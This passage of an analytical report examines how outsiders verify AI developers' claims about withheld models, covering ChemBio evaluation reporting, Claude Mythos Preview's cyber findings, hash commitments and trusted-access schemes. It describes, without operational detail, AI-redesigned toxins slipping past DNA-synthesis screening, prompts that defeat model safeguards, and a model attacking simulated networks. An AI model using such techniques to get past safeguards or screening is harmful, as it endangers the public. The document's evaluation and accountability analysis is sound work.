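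Testers have adapted by reporting more than one number. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results with and without credit for fallback. Opus models helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4 percent of the output in its tests of Fable 5.1.

According to The Batch's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic lets Opus 5 answer biology and chemistry questions because it considers the model less dangerous in those areas. Outsiders could therefore test it more fully on those subjects. This kind of policy restricts outside testing most on the subjects that the developer says are most dangerous.

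### What developers publish about biological and chemical risks

When outsiders can't run a test, they depend on the developer's account of it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a standard for such accounts, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. They point to other industries where companies misled the public about safety. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured evidence of heart risks from its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

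The STREAM standard has 28 criteria for reporting a test. Developers should state how many questions the test had, how they scored the answers, which version of the model they used and how well human experts did. They should also say which safeguards were on, because a developer can make a model look less dangerous by testing it with its filters active. The gap between Fable 5's two GPQA scores shows how large that effect can be. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer could meet all of them with a poor test.

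Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied these criteria in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, grading the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the developers could not have followed it because it did not exist yet. But the researchers chose reports that were among the most detailed available, so many others were probably worse. They also let the companies dispute the grades before finalizing them.

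Even the best-documented tests left out much of what a reader would need. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test of Opus 4, and Google at most 5 of 19 for any test of Gemini. None of the three gave an example question, fully explained how it had elicited the model's best performance, or said what results would have proved its conclusion wrong.

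Some of these omissions change what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how skilled it was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of those comparisons is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

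OpenAI's tests missed an improvement in o3 because of the format they used. In OpenAI's version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. OpenAI did not conceal the improvement, since it had stated which format it used and SecureBio recommended the harder one only after OpenAI's report came out. Outsiders discovered the difference because SecureBio could run the test again.

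Nobody outside Anthropic could easily check one of its tests of Opus 4, a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said the questions covered specific steps in making a weapon. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a good answer was a rough summary or precise instructions. These abilities differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and the same score could reflect any of them.

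A broader measure also suggests that AI companies disclose less than they did in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades companies on what they publish about their models and business. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. An average can also fall because an index adds companies or harder questions, so the drop doesn't prove that each company became more secretive.

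The best-scoring companies mostly sold to other businesses, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. This suggests that many gaps in transparency come from a lack of effort or customer pressure rather than fear of helping an attacker.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

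Even a thorough report is of little use for deciding whether to release a model if it appears after the release. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers complained about such a delay in an open letter to Google DeepMind, published by the campaign group PauseAI. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside organisations had tested them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June.

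The lawmakers called this a breach of trust. They objected that the short card had no substantive detail about outside tests and that Google would not confirm whether AISI had taken part. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, but it didn't give the results or explain the delay.

Google had called the March version a preview and said in May that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. The lawmakers wanted Google to count any version as deployed once the public could use it, and to commit to a timetable for future reports. Their definition is better for safety, since people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. Google did not cite an information hazard, so the episode shows that a commercial schedule alone can keep outsiders from checking a model.

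Other companies also disclosed little that year. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model because o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Outsiders can check some claims about a withheld model by examining what it produced. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. Anyone can run that check without OpenAI's permission, and the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

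A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the theorem in the manuscript, because a computer can verify a proof of something slightly different. Manuscripts without a formal proof need ordinary review, which is much slower. OpenAI warned that these manuscripts could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

Outsiders can't tell from the finished proofs how often the model succeeds, how much computing it used, or how much people helped. The same 722 good manuscripts could have come from 1,000 attempts, which would make the model remarkably reliable, or from 100,000, a success rate below 1 percent. To check claims about any of these, outsiders would need the model or a complete record of its attempts and costs.

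OpenAI could release the strongest evidence for its claim because publishing a proof harms nobody. A company that says its model can design a weapon cannot do the same, because the strongest evidence would be a working design, which would be harmful to publish.

### Which test details would help an attacker

In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details of dangerous-capability tests should stay secret, because publishing them could give attackers useful information or draw their attention to a method they had not considered. STREAM recommends that a developer leave these details out of its public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party. Reed and colleagues counted such a statement as meeting a STREAM criterion, so a developer need not lose marks for keeping a real hazard secret.

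This reply justifies withholding only some of the details that developers leave out. It is a strong reason to withhold questions and answers that supply missing steps in making a weapon, and prompts that still get past a model's safeguards. It gives no reason to omit the number of questions or the scores of human experts. The table applies the same reasoning to the main parts of a test.

| Detail | Would it help an attacker? | What the developer could publish |
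|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about making a weapon | Yes, if they supply missing steps | A redacted example |
| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | Yes, until the developer blocks them | Number of attempts and success rate |
| Scores for each step of an attack | Possibly, by showing where the model can replace an expert | A combined score |
| Elicitation method | Sometimes | The general technique and the effort spent |
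| Number of questions, scoring method, margin of error | Hardly | All of it |
| Human experts' scores | Hardly | All of them |
| Model version and active safeguards | Rarely | The version, and which kinds of safeguard were on |
| Result that would change the conclusion | Hardly | The threshold, before the test |

Even without attackers, developers would have a good reason to hide test questions, because later models may train on public ones and score well from memory. Independent testers also withhold questions. Sun and colleagues, for example, published only about a tenth of their 1,490 tasks. But Reed and colleagues point out that readers could learn a lot about a test from a single example, which wouldn't spoil the rest, and that OpenAI had already shown how to redact one. Anthropic could have published a redacted example from its 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers would have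 learned whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack.

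## How the claims for Claude Mythos Preview were checked, April to November 2026

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its best evidence of the model's danger was a list of unpatched flaws in widely used software. Anthropic kept most of the list secret because attackers could have used it. Outsiders have since been trying to work out how much of the company's claim was true.

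### What Anthropic claimed and withheld

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

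Anthropic described in detail only flaws that developers had already repaired. More than 99 percent of the others were still unrepaired, and Anthropic acknowledged that this limited what it could report. It also withheld the model from the public, but gave access through Project Glasswing to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days.

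The announcement claimed that the model finds many real flaws and that it can turn flaws into working attacks. These claims need different evidence, because a long list of real flaws would support only the first. The ability to produce working attacks was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing the model, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They were most concerned that Mythos Preview could combine several flaws into a complete attack.

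### The first criticisms

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Observer that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. Without knowing how often the model reports flaws that don't exist, readers can't tell whether it is usually right or reports almost everything and is sometimes right. Khlaaf also objected that Anthropic had not allowed even a limited release for independent evaluation. In her view, it presented the restriction as a public service when the effect was to stop experts from validating its claims. AI Now Institute's *'Safety first' puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* reproduces her comments.

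Anthropic had published some comparisons, but with its own earlier model. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* notes that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on a well-known cybersecurity test, compared with 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Newport adds that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 previously unknown flaws, some decades old.

Bruce Schneier and David Lie also asked about false alarms, in an essay published in The Globe and Mail and then on Schneier on Security as *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. The closest figure to an error rate in April came from 198 reports reviewed by Anthropic's security contractors, who agreed with the model's severity rating 89 percent of the time. Schneier and Lie called this impressive but incomplete. It covered a small part of the "thousands" and didn't show how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong,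 so outsiders couldn't tell whether the published examples were typical.

Schneier and Lie also objected that Anthropic was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that people who depended on the rest had no say. This objection would hold even if every number were right. They thought it sensible to start with the largest vendors. But a model works best on software like the code it was trained on, and there is much less public code for medical devices or industrial controls. An attacker who knows such systems well could supply the expertise that the model lacks. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted access for academics and specialists in these fields, along with independent audits and mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures. They didn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and took its restraint as a sign of seriousness.

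### AISLE's tests with small open models

AISLE, a security company, tried to find out how much of this ability was new. Its founder, Fort, concludes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system used to find flaws matters more than the model inside it. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it runs such a system, using whichever models suit the task.

AISLE isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them with open weights. All eight models detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model produced a full explanation of it, another produced a partial one, and one classified the code as secure.

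These tests measured whether models could recognize a flaw in a function AISLE had already selected. A model scanning an operating system would first have to find that function among an enormous amount of sound code. AISLE also gave some models hints about what to consider. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone, though he argues that a good scanning system would narrow the search in the same way. AISLE's own record supports him better than the tests do. He reports that since mid-2025 its system has found more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects, using a range of models and without needing Mythos Preview.

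After AISLE published, a reader noticed that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when he gave it the repaired code. AISLE then tested seven models on both versions, up to three times each. The models found the flaw in all 20 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. Only one model got every run right.

Suppose that one function in 100 has a flaw, and that a model catches every flawed one but also flags sound code at the rate AISLE found, 13 in 19, or about 68 percent. In 100 functions it would raise one true alarm and about 68 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be right. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms, because repaired code closely resembles faulty code. Even so, a perfect detection score means little without the false-alarm rate, as Khlaaf, Schneier and Lie had said of Anthropic's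 results.

Schneier and Lie cited AISLE as having replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with cheaper models. This overstates the results, because no small model had found the flaws in the first place. AISLE also didn't test whether the models could carry out an attack. It asked them to plan one under a difficult constraint, and none proposed the method that Mythos Preview had used. Several suggested other methods, which AISLE didn't run. Fort accepts that building attacks may depend more on having a leading model than finding flaws does. His results therefore weaken Anthropic's claim to a rare ability to find flaws, but hardly address its main worry.

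### The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview, directly tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one set of tasks, a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

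AISI also built a simulated company network that can be captured in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. These successes show that the model can do the task, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often it would succeed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

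Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which included industrial equipment. AISI said this did not show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary computing part. Anthropic later said AISI had reported that the model had solved both simulations.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been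 given access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

AISI's evaluation is the best outside evidence from the first weeks, because AISI designed the tests, compared several companies' models and published a failure along with the successes. It partly answers Khlaaf's complaint that nobody independent could evaluate the model. AISI did not set out to verify the thousands of flaws.

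### Results from software developers

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported a less impressive result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). He never got to use Mythos Preview, but somebody with access scanned curl with it and sent him a report. Of the five vulnerabilities listed, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

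Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had, but those tools had left few problems to find in curl. Other AI systems had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the preceding months, according to Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reports that Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, though part of the difference could come from how hard Mozilla searched each time. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Its team thought the false-positive rate was better than that of human testers, but the update doesn't give the rate.

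Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed about fifteen cybersecurity tests along with reports like these, and found a major advance in building exploits. Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw. But in June, Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The curl result partly supports his claim, while the Firefox result counts against it. He also lacked the data to settle the question.

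### How the hash commitments work

Anthropic couldn't publish unrepaired flaws in April, but it could commit itself to what it would publish later. It did this with hash commitments. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a document, and publishing it now lets people confirm later that the document hasn't changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Anthropic writes up a flaw in a file with a fixed format. The file names the software, describes the problem and how to reproduce it, and records how severe the model and any outside reviewer thought it was.
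2. Anthropic runs the file through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a string of 512 bits. It publishes the string and keeps the file sealed.
3. It reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the software and gives them time to repair it.
4. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the same formula on the file and compare the result with the string published earlier.

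Changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different string. The chance that an altered file would match the string by accident is about 1 in 2⁵¹², or 1 in 10¹⁵⁴, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a matching file. Recovering the file from the string is also impractical, because an attacker could only guess the contents and test each guess, and the file contains too much detail for that.

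A match therefore shows that the exact text existed when the hash appeared. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic had updated its public list only twice by late summer, both times in bulk. Outsiders can vouch only for the day somebody saw or saved the hash.

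Once Anthropic publishes the file, the hash shows that Anthropic didn't write the report after someone else had found the problem. It doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, because a mistaken report can be hashed too, and the severity in the file is only someone's opinion. People then have to reproduce the flaw to check whether it is real and how serious it is.

The hashes also don't show that the published flaws are typical, because Anthropic chooses which findings to publish hashes for. On 2 November its list had 7,349 entries, equal to about 19 percent of everything its models had flagged. Anthropic never removes a hash, so it can't quietly drop a report that turns out to be wrong. Garrity, of the security vendor VulnCheck, counted 245 withdrawn entries when the list showed only 202 flaws as fixed. But when Anthropic withdraws a report before disclosure, the file stays sealed,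 so outsiders can't learn whether the report was false, repeated a known problem, or had merely been edited and given a new hash.

### The figures of 2 November

Anthropic also publishes running totals of the flaws found in the open-source software it scans. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The dashboard includes flaws found by other Claude models, so it can't show how much better Mythos Preview is than those models.

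| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates (everything the models flagged) | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8% of candidates) |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2 percent is the figure that Khlaaf, Schneier and Lie had asked for, but it covers only the candidates that the firms reviewed. Those aren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritises flaws it considers critical or high in severity, so the share of real flaws among the other 31,590 could be higher or lower. The share among all 37,966 candidates would be 15.8 percent (6,009 flaws) if none of the unreviewed ones were real, and 99.0 percent if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the published totals aren't enough to narrow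 the range. The number of unreviewed candidates has also grown by half since May, although the firms have now reviewed more than three times as many candidates as they had then.

Anthropic engaged the six firms, sends them the findings and publishes the totals. The check is not independent, because Anthropic chose both the firms and the sample, but the firms have professional reputations to protect and did reject 367 candidates.

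Anthropic also uses "confirmed" generously. It counts any real flaw, even one that someone had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, nobody can normally reach the faulty code. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, mainly because many were duplicates of its own findings. The outside firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 findings that maintainers received. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, or 63 percent, without outside review, sometimes because maintainers had asked for them that way. It warns that these may include false positives.

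The firms gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude for 88.0 percent of 1,868 findings, close to the 89 percent that Anthropic cited in April. Agreement was much lower on critical ratings, which matter most. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on 170, or 56 percent, and rated most of the rest high.

Other samples show a wider gap. In May, reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed only 62.4 percent as both real and that severe. In the November comparison, the firms put 96 percent of such findings in the top two categories. That figure is probably higher because the comparison covers only findings on the public list, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports the serious ones first, so findings that reviewers downgraded are less likely to be on the list. Maintainers, who know their own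 software best, were stricter still. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent when maintainers rated the same findings.

Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than confirmed findings. Maintainers don't work for Anthropic and spend their own time on repairs, so a patch is good evidence that someone independent took the report seriously. By November they had patched 629 flaws, or 12.4 percent of those reported. Schneier had written in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy" about the first results, in which almost nothing had a patch.

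In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low patch rate: most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were so overwhelmed that some asked it to slow down. The first explanation is now weaker. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those 1,596 reports would still lack a known patch more than five months later, though some were probably duplicates that Anthropic no longer counts. A shortage of people to make repairs is still a plausible explanation, but the patch rate would also be low if maintainers thought many of the reported flaws weren't worth fixing.

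When Garrity looked, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed list showed only 202. He suspected that Anthropic had relied on AI to compile the list and hadn't reviewed it enough, though he had no direct evidence. Anthropic now publishes a hash of the underlying data with each update. Readers can use it to confirm that the page matches Anthropic's records, but not that the records are correct.

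### Which criticisms still stand

Anthropic first gave a substantial false-positive figure on 22 May, 45 days after the announcement and within the 90 days it had promised. By then others had acted on its claims. Within about ten days of the announcement, German banks were consulting the authorities, and the Bank of England said that testing of AI risks had intensified. They had to rely mainly on AISI's tests and 198 reviewed reports.

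Khlaaf's request for a comparison with existing tools remains largely unmet. AISI and others have compared Mythos Preview with other AI models. Comparing it with conventional security software would mean running both on the same code and counting the real flaws and false alarms from each. Anthropic cited a flaw that automated tests missed despite running the line of code containing it five million times, but one missed flaw is little evidence of how the model and conventional tools compare overall.

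The objection to one company choosing whose systems to defend first is also still valid, because Anthropic has since widened access but still decides who qualifies. It came close to conceding this objection in April, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

The outside firms could answer Schneier and Lie's question about the unfiltered output with little extra work. Reviewing 400 candidates drawn at random from all 37,966 would let them estimate the share that are real flaws to within about 5 percentage points. That is about one-sixteenth of the reviewing they have already done, and publishing the estimate would not identify any flaw.

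## The reply that vetted researchers can be given access

Much of what outsiders know about Mythos Preview comes from people to whom Anthropic gave access, such as AISI's testers and Mozilla's engineers. Defenders of withholding think laboratories could grant such access more widely. They argue that the danger comes from unrestricted spread, so a laboratory can keep a model or dataset from the public and still share it with the people who would study it or use it for defence.

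Some made-up numbers show why vetted access is attractive. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse a model. If 10 million people could use it, about 1,000 would misuse it. If the laboratory admitted only 5,000 people, chosen at random, the expected number would be 0.5, and vetting that caught nine in ten would reduce it to 0.05. But people with bad intentions have more reason to apply. If they were 100 times as common among applicants, the laboratory would admit about 50 of them without vetting and 5 with it. Careful vetting therefore matters a great deal, but the results would be the same if someone other than the laboratory did it equally well.

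A Microsoft-led study in *Science* in October 2025 is a good example of this reply in practice. The researchers used AI protein-design tools to rewrite dangerous proteins such as the poison ricin, and found that the new versions could get past the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with outside partners to find such weaknesses and develop patches. The team published only after screening companies had widely adopted the patches. This was close to responsible disclosure as EFF meant it in 2019, because the team could delay publication until a fix was in place.

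Microsoft then handed the riskier data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Researchers who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, their affiliation and how they intend to use it, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Scientists who are approved can therefore try to replicate the work without Microsoft's permission.

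### How a trusted access scheme works

Anthropic's classifiers interrupt a lot of legitimate security work, such as analysing malware. Its Cyber Verification Program relaxes them for approved users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and checking reported flaws. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers, but they need a paid plan.
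- Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each.
- Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people per organisation.

To be vetted, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work, and Anthropic lists what it accepts from four kinds of applicant: in-house security teams, testing firms, smaller testing firms and government teams. Universities may apply to the program, but an academic group that wants to measure how well Claude builds exploits doesn't fit any of these categories well. Anthropic reviews every new Specialized Access application with the US government.

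OpenAI's equivalent began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added more tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem as one factor. This criterion suits someone who protects a network better than someone who wants to test OpenAI's claims. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, which makes it hard for a biologist without an institution to qualify.

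**What approval covers.** Anthropic's program changes only its cybersecurity filters. The biology filters still apply to its members, and biologists need separate approval. Even after Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks in August, the model still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the less restricted version of the next model, Mythos 5.1, is available only through trusted access programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI gives approved life scientists more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* directs applicants to their account representative, so a laboratory that isn't already a customer starts at a disadvantage.

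**Monitoring.** Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data, though organisations already exempt from data retention can stay exempt. Its staff can review requests that its systems flag. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for biological AI, explains why a scheme needs both identity checks and monitoring. Monitoring can catch a user who passes the identity checks but gradually turns to misuse, and the checks make it possible to connect that misuse to a person. Banks similarly verify a customer's identity and then watch the account for signs of money laundering.

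Cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 support this argument, although they aren't described as involving members of its access programs. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In another case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a project on the chikungunya virus, but the operator returned with new identities.

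Monitoring is a drawback for critics, however, because a researcher looking for weaknesses in a company's safeguards has to let the company see the prompts, and so perhaps the findings, before publication. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Fable 5 because of a similar requirement.

Anthropic lets members of its cyber program disclose flaws they find in software, in coordination with its maintainers, but the program's guide contains no guarantee that they may publish what they learn about Claude. IBBIS has approved users sign agreements with non-disclosure terms, which is understandable because it gives them files it can't reliably take back.

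**Refusal and removal.** Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. An earlier version of the *Cyber Verification Program* guide, also from October, listed possible grounds for refusal, including an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. The newer guide omits the list, and neither version offers an appeal to anyone outside the company.

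Appeals matter because vetters make mistakes. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing OpenAI's identity check but still being turned away. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had accepted the same person at once. This is a single anonymous complaint, so it can't show how often two companies reach opposite decisions about the same applicant.

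| Scheme | Who may enter | Who decides | What they get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that protect critical software or infrastructure | Anthropic, now working with the US government | Mythos models | Strict security controls; confidentiality terms, since loosened |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals; organisations only in the upper tiers | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Claude models with fewer cyber blocks | Data retention by default |
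| Anthropic's access for biologists | Approved life scientists | Anthropic | Mythos models | Safeguards stay on, adapted to the field |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individuals and organisations | OpenAI | Advanced models for dual-use security work | More information on request |
| OpenAI, life sciences | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | OpenAI | More detailed dual-use answers | Monitoring; weapons help stays blocked |
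| Protein-design data | Researchers with a relevant project | IBBIS's expert committee | Data and code, sorted by hazard | Non-disclosure terms |

Most of these schemes admit people to use a model, not to check its developer's claims. A biologist with access to Mythos 5.1 can study prions, which spreads some of the model's benefits beyond Anthropic but doesn't test whether the model is dangerous enough to withhold. A Red Team member could come closer to testing that by measuring what the model can do with fewer filters, if the contract allowed publication.

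### Who gets in

Of these schemes, only Glasswing has even a rough public membership figure. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* puts it at around 50 technology and finance companies, plus the Pentagon. Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to publish how many people their verification programs have accepted or refused, what share are academics, or which countries they work in. Microsoft's account of the IBBIS arrangement gives no count of requests either.

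The total number of researchers admitted would reveal little unless the company also published its refusals. Suppose 100 applicants want to defend networks and another 100 want to test a company's claims. If the company accepts 80 of the first group and 40 of the second, it can truthfully announce that it has admitted 120 outside experts, while turning away most of the people who might contradict it. This may be unintentional, since a rule that favours experienced security teams could have the same effect. Publishing acceptances and refusals by type of applicant and country would expose the imbalance and be of little help to an attacker.

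### Independence by permission

When a company can refuse access, it may choose researchers likely to be friendly, and those it admits may soften their criticism to be let back in. AI access schemes are too new for anyone to have studied this closely, but social media research offers a well-documented comparison.

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to work with academics to study how its platforms affected that year's US election. Facebook (2020) promised not to pay the academics or restrict their questions and conclusions. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the team and chose 15 colleagues. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, they also agreed in advance to publish whatever they found without interference. When the first papers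 appeared, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer, attending more than 500 hours of meetings and conducting 41 interviews. In *Science* he called the research rigorous and trustworthy, but described it as "independence by permission" and advised against using the project as a model. He explained why to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

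The academics controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results. But Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them design and test new changes to its platforms. They never had the raw data on individual users, though they could check code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it.

They also depended on Meta to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who follows whom and understood the answer to be no. After *Science* accepted its paper, a Meta researcher said that the team could have used network data, and that another team was working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

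Meta also influenced the order of the work. The team planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they thought least likely to find large effects. So the first headlines suggested that Facebook had not done much to polarise voters. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, which was an innocent reason to start with them. Still, the University of Wisconsin-Madison quotes Wagner as concluding that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

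Wagner trusted the academics' answers, and when Meta wanted to publish its own interpretation before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected and Meta waited. The case therefore doesn't support the cruder objection that permission makes academics dishonest. But permission did affect which questions they could ask, with what data, and in what order. This influence would be hard to detect in AI research, because a reader of a sound paper can't see the experiments that a company ruled out.

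These academics were also in an unusually strong position. They had their own funding and public-relations team, which many researchers could not afford. Stroud and Tucker already held posts at Social Science One, an initiative that arranges partnerships between academics and companies, and Wagner accepted that its scholars could be seen as already vetted by Meta. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* objects that oversight can't depend on elite American researchers with a carefully negotiated invitation. A graduate student using a Claude account has far less bargaining power and needs new permission whenever a study requires a model outside the approved tier.

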